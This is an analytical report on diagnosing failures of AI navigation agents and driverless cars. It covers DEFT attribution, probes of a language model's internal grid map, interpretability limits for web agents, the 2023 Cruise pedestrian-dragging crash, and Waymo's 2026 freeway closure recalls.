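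DEFT explains a run in two ways. One part, the Mask Head, looks for critical steps. It learns to replace as many of the navigator's moves as possible with random ones while keeping the total reward close to normal. The moves it does not replace are the critical ones, since changing them would affect the result.

The other part, the Action Head, looks for the parts of the image behind each move. Because the navigator's own network is unavailable, DEFT trains four substitute networks to imitate it and computes an attribution map for each. It uses integrated gradients, which gradually turns a blank image O′ into the real image O and adds up how strongly each pixel affects the chosen move:

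IGᵢ = (Oᵢ − O′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂π(O′ + α(O − O′)) / ∂Oᵢ dα

Here π is the substitute's probability for the move. DEFT then averages the four maps.

The tests give more support to the choice of critical steps than to the image maps. The researchers compared the reward lost by randomizing DEFT's critical steps with the reward lost by randomizing other steps. The relative loss was 4.13 for NavGPT, 1.28 for MapGPT and 3.15 for NavGPT-2. A simpler method based on the estimated value of each action scored 3.97, 1.16 and 3.26. A second measure, fidelity, compares each step's predicted importance with its actual effect. DEFT's fidelity scores ranged from 0.15 to 0.77 and were the best for all three navigators.

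To test the image maps, the researchers restored the most important pixels first and measured how often the navigator kept its original choice. DEFT scored 0.75, 0.70 and 0.78 for the three navigators, at most 0.01 above the best alternative for each. NavGPT's map is also limited because the language model that chooses its moves never sees the image; other programs describe the scene to it in words. The map can show what a substitute network used, but not whether the description or the language model caused the wrong turn on the stairs.

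The substitutes also learn from shortest-path corrections and rewards, so they may choose correctly at the step where the navigator fails. The map would then explain a decision that the navigator did not make. On a scale where 1 means identical routes, NavGPT's repeated runs had a similarity of 0.60 to each other, and the substitutes' routes had a similarity of 0.55 to NavGPT's. That is close to the best one could expect, given how inconsistent NavGPT is. But similarity over whole routes doesn't guarantee agreement at the failed step, and NavGPT might not make the same mistake on a second run.

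In a study, 20 participants identified the cause of a failure in 64% of cases with DEFT and 30% with a combination of two existing methods. They also judged DEFT's explanations more intuitive in 78% of trials. An intuitive explanation can still be wrong about the network, so the stronger evidence for DEFT comes from changing the navigator's moves.

### Reading a map from a language model

Researchers can look inside an open-weight language model for a map of the space it is navigating. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete grid as text and moved to a goal one square at a time. The researchers trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space.

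A small nonlinear network classified about 70 to 75% of squares correctly, compared with 39% for a linear probe. The resulting maps were blurred, with several squares near the goal marked as the goal. After the model had written out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, possibly because its activity then related more to the next move.

The researchers used these maps to explain bad moves. If the goal is to the east but the model's internal map places it to the north, moving north makes sense given that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. The researchers concluded that many failures come from inaccurate representations rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

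This figure needs a baseline, because two of the four possible moves on an open grid usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even an unrelated map would make some wrong moves look right. Maps decoded from other grids would show how often this happens. The decoded maps also predicted the model's moves less well than the real grid did (82.5% against about 87% on average), so the model must have had better information than the probe recovered, or obtained it later while reasoning. Patching all layers at once changed the model's moves at certain tokens, while patching a single layer did not, but this does not show that the model uses the particular map the probe found.

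Arghal and colleagues originally planned to include partial observability. In that version, fog covered every square the agent had not yet seen, and the model received the full history of its moves. It ran into walls, retraced its steps unnecessarily and entered dead ends it had already found. More reasoning did not help. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but still made the other mistakes. The researchers therefore left partial observability for later work.

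That decision made the main experiment easier to interpret, but it left out a revealing kind of failure, in which the model re-entered dead ends that were visible in the text. Decoding the map just before the model re-entered a dead end would help show whether it had failed to represent the dead end or had represented it and gone in anyway. Newer models may no longer make these mistakes.

### Failures that develop over many steps

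Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, argue that present methods will often fall short for language-model agents. Their 2026 position paper, whose authors include Stein, distinguishes surface-level failures, such as a missing bracket in a command, from trajectory-level failures, in which each action may look reasonable but the plan is wrong. They argue that methods for tracing behaviour to parts of a network rely on three assumptions that trajectory-level failures tend to break:

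- Localizability means that a few components or input positions cause the behaviour.
- Stationarity means that the inputs stay comparable, so that a researcher can change one thing and hold the rest fixed. After one different action, an agent sees different pages or rooms.
- A closed system means that the result depends only on the model. A website can change between two runs.

To illustrate the problem, the researchers studied a language model that used live websites. At each step it received a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions referred to something not on the list. Asked to find a particular car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that did not exist. The researchers strengthened and weakened many combinations of network components. The best combination corrected only 8.9% of these errors and spoiled 2.4% of the valid actions.

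A probe was more successful, distinguishing coming errors from valid actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model had produced any output. Shifting the model's activity along a direction found by a probe at a slightly later point corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. But when the researchers changed only the format of the action list, the correction rate fell to 58%.

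These results support the claim that no small set of components causes the errors. They are weaker evidence that present methods cannot help, because one direction was enough to prevent most of the errors in the original format. Aghzal and colleagues reply that this result still doesn't identify which components or parts of the page led the model to its mistaken plan. Their evidence comes from one model and one type of task.

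The objection about stationarity is also weaker for simulated robots. A researcher can restore the exact state from 20 steps before a failure, change one part of the policy's activity and rerun the policy from there, which is impossible on a live website. Repeating this from earlier and earlier steps could show when the failure became unavoidable.

Probes are harder to train and test when failures are rare. The web experiment's recordings contained about 675 errors. If the agent had failed once in 1,000 actions, the same recordings would have contained about two.

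## Driverless cars on public roads

Investigators have to reconstruct a crash on a public road from sensor recordings, video and the software's log of what it detected and planned, because they can't rerun it from an earlier step as researchers can with a simulated robot's failure. Engineers used this method to study a Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023. Waymo's account of why its cars kept entering closed freeway lanes in 2026 also seems to be based on reviews of recorded events. Neither company has published an explanation based on the internal features of its networks, like those proposed for GTRS and iPad.

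Both companies have said that neural networks do much of their cars' perception and prediction of other road users, and Waymo has also described learned planning. It is much less clear whether the parts that failed were learned. A company that recalls a vehicle or its software in the United States files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that has a field for the cause of the defect. That field contains "NR" in Cruise's report and is blank in Waymo's June 2026 report. In these reports, Cruise names a "collision detection subsystem" and Waymo names its whole driving system, but neither company attributes the problem to a network or a hand-written rule.

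### How the Cruise car came to drag a pedestrian

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. Exponent's analysis, which is public in redacted form, gives this sequence:

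1. The Cruise car braked just before the impact but only slowed from 19.1 to 18.6 miles per hour. It ran into the woman and stopped with her underneath.
2. The collision detection subsystem classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, although the front had hit her.
3. After a side collision of this kind, the software was designed to pull over out of traffic, so the car started moving again.
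4. It dragged the woman about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 miles per hour.
5. It stopped for good when its diagnostics detected abnormal wheel motion. The software had still not recognized that there was a person under the car.

According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car continued instead of making an emergency stop because it failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her, and got its own location wrong.

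Missing information explains little of this failure. Most of the woman's body was hidden beneath the car, but her feet and lower legs stayed visible to a wide-angle camera on its left side. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. A remote operator looking at the same camera image would probably have recognized the legs.

Even without the legs, the available evidence suggested that she was under the car. Suppose that, just after the impact, the software had assigned equal probabilities to her being under the car and to her having been thrown clear. Suppose also that the sensors would report no pedestrian nearby 90% of the time if she was underneath, but only 10% of the time if she was lying in the open. A report of no pedestrian should then have raised the probability that she was underneath from 50% to 90%. A system that drops a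 person from its record when it can no longer detect her will instead treat the same report as a sign that the road is clear.

The software may also have misused information when it chose to pull over. Leaving the traffic lane after a side scrape is sensible because it reduces the risk of another crash. But moving with a person underneath is so dangerous that the car should stay still if there is even a small chance that someone is there. If the software's response depended only on which side had been hit, it left out the most important fact about the collision, that the car had hit a pedestrian.

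Exponent also found that a human driver would have performed better. A driver who has just felt a collision with a person can get out and look, so the human in this comparison could gather information that the car could not. The car could still have stayed where it was until someone checked, with little downside.

It is harder to say which error was decisive. If the software had recognized a frontal impact or the person's legs, the car might have stayed still despite the other errors. Engineers could test this by replaying the recording through the software and correcting one error at a time. The errors may also have had a common cause, since a person thrown from another car and trapped underneath is an unusual input for every part of the system. If so, multiplying the separate probabilities of the three errors would greatly underestimate the probability of the accident.

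### What the Cruise recall changed

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. According to Cruise, one reason was that it had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later and filed the recall of 950 vehicles in early November.

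NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after a collision when the car should remain stationary. The description does not mention the failure to track the woman's legs or the error about the car's location. Cruise wrote a software update to correct the post-collision behavior and, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, installed it on test cars with human supervisors.

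This could still be a good repair. A car that stays stopped after any serious impact doesn't need to recognize a person underneath it, so the rule protects against several perception errors. But Cruise never resumed driverless service before General Motors ended its robotaxi work in December 2024, so the update was never tested in the conditions that had produced the crash.

At the time of the recall, Cruise estimated that without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/N bound, it would take 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below those levels. Replaying the crash and many variations of it in simulation would be much faster, but would cover only the variations someone thought to include.

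### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

The Waymo failures happened many times, so there is more evidence about their cause. The company described the early ones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarize a November recall report that covers later events.

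| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past signs closing the ramps | Limits on freeway driving, then operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | New limits on freeway driving; software update from June 16; return to freeways from June 25 |
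| October 1 to November 6 | Eight entries into closed lanes | Software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars enter freeway lanes closed off with cones | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 |
| November 17 | The California order becomes public | Waymo pauses driverless freeway rides nationwide |
| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls | Cars stay off freeways while Waymo works on a remedy |

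Another event contributed to California's decision. A day after three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Rivers reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

The sources disagree about when the Burlingame entry happened. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates it to November 5, which would put it before the latest software update. According to the November recall report, as summarized by Rivers and Wilkins, three cars entered closed lanes on November 9. KQED's *Hazard to Public Safety*, published on November 17, places the Burlingame entry in the previous week, which fits November 9 but not November 5. If November 9 is right, the cars entered the closure three days after an update meant to reduce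 such events.

The DMV told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations were "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, even after the restrictions and corrections that followed the events of May 18. The order covers both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

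### Failing to recognize a closure or giving it too little weight

In its June recall report, Waymo says its cars entered construction zones because they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" did not recognize the zones. A car that recognizes a zone but enters it to avoid another hazard has misused the information, whereas a car that doesn't recognize the zone has not represented it. The "and/or" leaves unclear which failure occurred and whether it was the same in every case.

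For the Phoenix events, the report says the cars "did not recognize" the signs closing the ramps. The signs were presumably visible, so these look like cases of unrepresented information. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have given the cars the locations in advance. Its later operational changes were meant to identify such zones better. Cars without advance notice lacked useful information, but they should not have needed it to obey the signs.

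For the Bay Area events, both explanations remain possible, and they could easily produce the same behaviour. Suppose that a car can stay behind a hazard at a cost of 4 or drive through a gap in the cones. The planner calculates the expected cost of entering as the probability that the lane is closed, multiplied by the cost of driving in a closed lane:

| Condition of the software | Probability of closure | Cost of a closed lane | Expected cost of entering | Choice |
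|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 0.30 | 10 | 3.0 | Enter |
| Wrong priority | 0.95 | 4 | 3.8 | Enter |
| Both corrected | 0.95 | 10 | 9.5 | Stay |

This example is invented, and nobody outside Waymo knows whether its planner makes such a calculation. If the logs do record such an estimate, Waymo's engineers could look it up to distinguish between the two explanations, but an outside observer could not, because they see only that the car drove between the cones.

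Waymo's June update changed both. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, the update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Making these changes together was sensible for safety, but it weakens the update as a test of either explanation. Even if the entries had stopped completely, it would have been unclear which change had stopped them. The poor-recognition car in the example would also stay out if the penalty for a closed lane were raised to 20, even with its recognition unchanged.

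Slowing down when a lane might be closed is useful whichever explanation is correct. The car can respond to a 30% chance of a closure instead of treating the lane as open until a closure is nearly certain, and its sensors have more time to gather evidence.

The eight entries in October and early November show that the June update did not solve the problem, but it may still have made entries less frequent. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars encountered in spring and autumn. If they encountered 1,000 in spring and 10,000 in autumn, the rate would have fallen from 1.3% (13 entries in April and May) to 0.11% (11 in October and November). If they encountered equal numbers, the improvement would be slight. The recalled fleet grew only from 3,871 to 4,488 vehicles, but the amount of freeway driving per vehicle may have changed much more.

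The new cause is just as unclear. Wilkins quotes a description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. He attributes these words to the DMV, but the link in his article leads to the November recall report. The description could again refer to a failure to recognize the closed lanes, a failure to avoid them once recognized, or both.

Well before the autumn events, the safety researcher Philip Koopman had criticized this pattern of repairs. He pointed out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the operational changes made after the Phoenix events had not prevented the Bay Area ones a month later. A likely reason is that knowing where planned closures are does not help a car that misreads cones or gives them too little weight. The repeated failures are some evidence that a lack of advance notice was not the whole problem.

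A fix for how Waymo's cars pass school buses seems to have gone similarly. In the September 2025 event that led to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, a Waymo car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. Because it slowed, the car probably detected the bus, but it may have failed to register the sign or judged too early that it could go. Waymo updated the software, but most of the violations that federal investigators are now reviewing happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

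### A police officer out of view

Waymo's other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that it followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. The car probably stopped as directed, lost sight of the officer and started moving again.

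This is the clearest example of partial observability among the Waymo events. When the car moved, a passing truck was blocking its view of the officer, so its sensors could not show whether the officer was still signalling it to stop. But the car had received the signal shortly before, and the order still applied while the officer was hidden. The car needed to remember the signal and obey it until the officer gave another or clearly stopped directing traffic.

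The failure therefore resembles that of the recurrent agents whose memory contained little about spaces behind them. Either the Waymo software dropped the signal from its record when the officer disappeared, or it kept the signal but gave more weight to something else, such as a green light. The public descriptions do not show which happened. Waymo could test this by replaying the scene with the officer hidden for one second, then two, then five. If the car always moved off after the officer had been hidden for about the same time, the software plausibly failed because its record of the signal expired. If the car moved only when the light was green, it more likely gave the light too much weight.

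Waymo finished updating the software on November 6, before it filed the recall, so unlike the freeway problem, this one has a completed remedy. A month of driving may not include many cases in which a truck hides an officer, so it may be a weak test of the update.

### What 270 million miles can show

Despite these incidents, the average record is very good. Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. Potter also cites the company's figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

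A sample of 270 million miles gives a fairly precise average. Suppose comparable human drivers would have four injury crashes per million miles, or 1,080 over that distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 194. If those crashes are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 79 to 85%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The result depends more on which human drivers are used for comparison, because crash rates differ between city streets, freeways and rural roads.

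The figure is much less informative about rare situations, because a fleet could have a defect like Cruise's and still have an excellent average. A type of accident that injures someone once in 100 million miles, the low end of Cruise's estimate for its own defect, would be expected to add about three crashes to the 194, making the reduction 81.7% instead of 82%. There would also be a 7% chance that no such accident had happened in 270 million miles.

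The closed-lane events would not affect the figure even if they were common. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn entries, so they add nothing to a count of injury crashes, and they happened after the analysis ended. But a car that drives at speed past construction workers has failed in an important way even if it hits nobody. Measuring that risk would require the number of closures the cars encountered, the share they entered, and the chance of injury per entry.

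An average also depends on where the cars drive. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were presumably on other roads. If a defect appears only at freeway closures, it will appear more often as freeway driving increases, even if the software doesn't change. Policy F's success rate fell for the same reason when layout 137 became more common.

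The timing of the events suggests that they were not isolated, although Waymo called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. The 13 entries in April and May happened on three days, with five on one day and seven on another, and the three cars on November 9 appear to have entered the same closure. Cars with the same software may all make the same mistake at a set of cones where human drivers would make different ones. Failures can therefore come in groups, so the number of separate closures is a better measure of the evidence than the number of cars that entered them.

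This matters for California's decision about when to let Waymo back on the state's freeways. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has set no timetable. If Waymo's cars passed 300 independent and representative closures without entering any, the 3/N bound would show with 95% confidence that they enter fewer than 1% of such closures. The test would need many different closures, because 300 passes of the same one would show almost nothing about how the cars handle others.

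As of November 30, Waymo was still working on the freeway remedy, and its cars were avoiding freeways. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists the five affected areas as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Driverless rides on city streets continue, and Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Waymo can use those tests to collect examples of closures at much lower risk, since a person can take over when the car heads for the cones.
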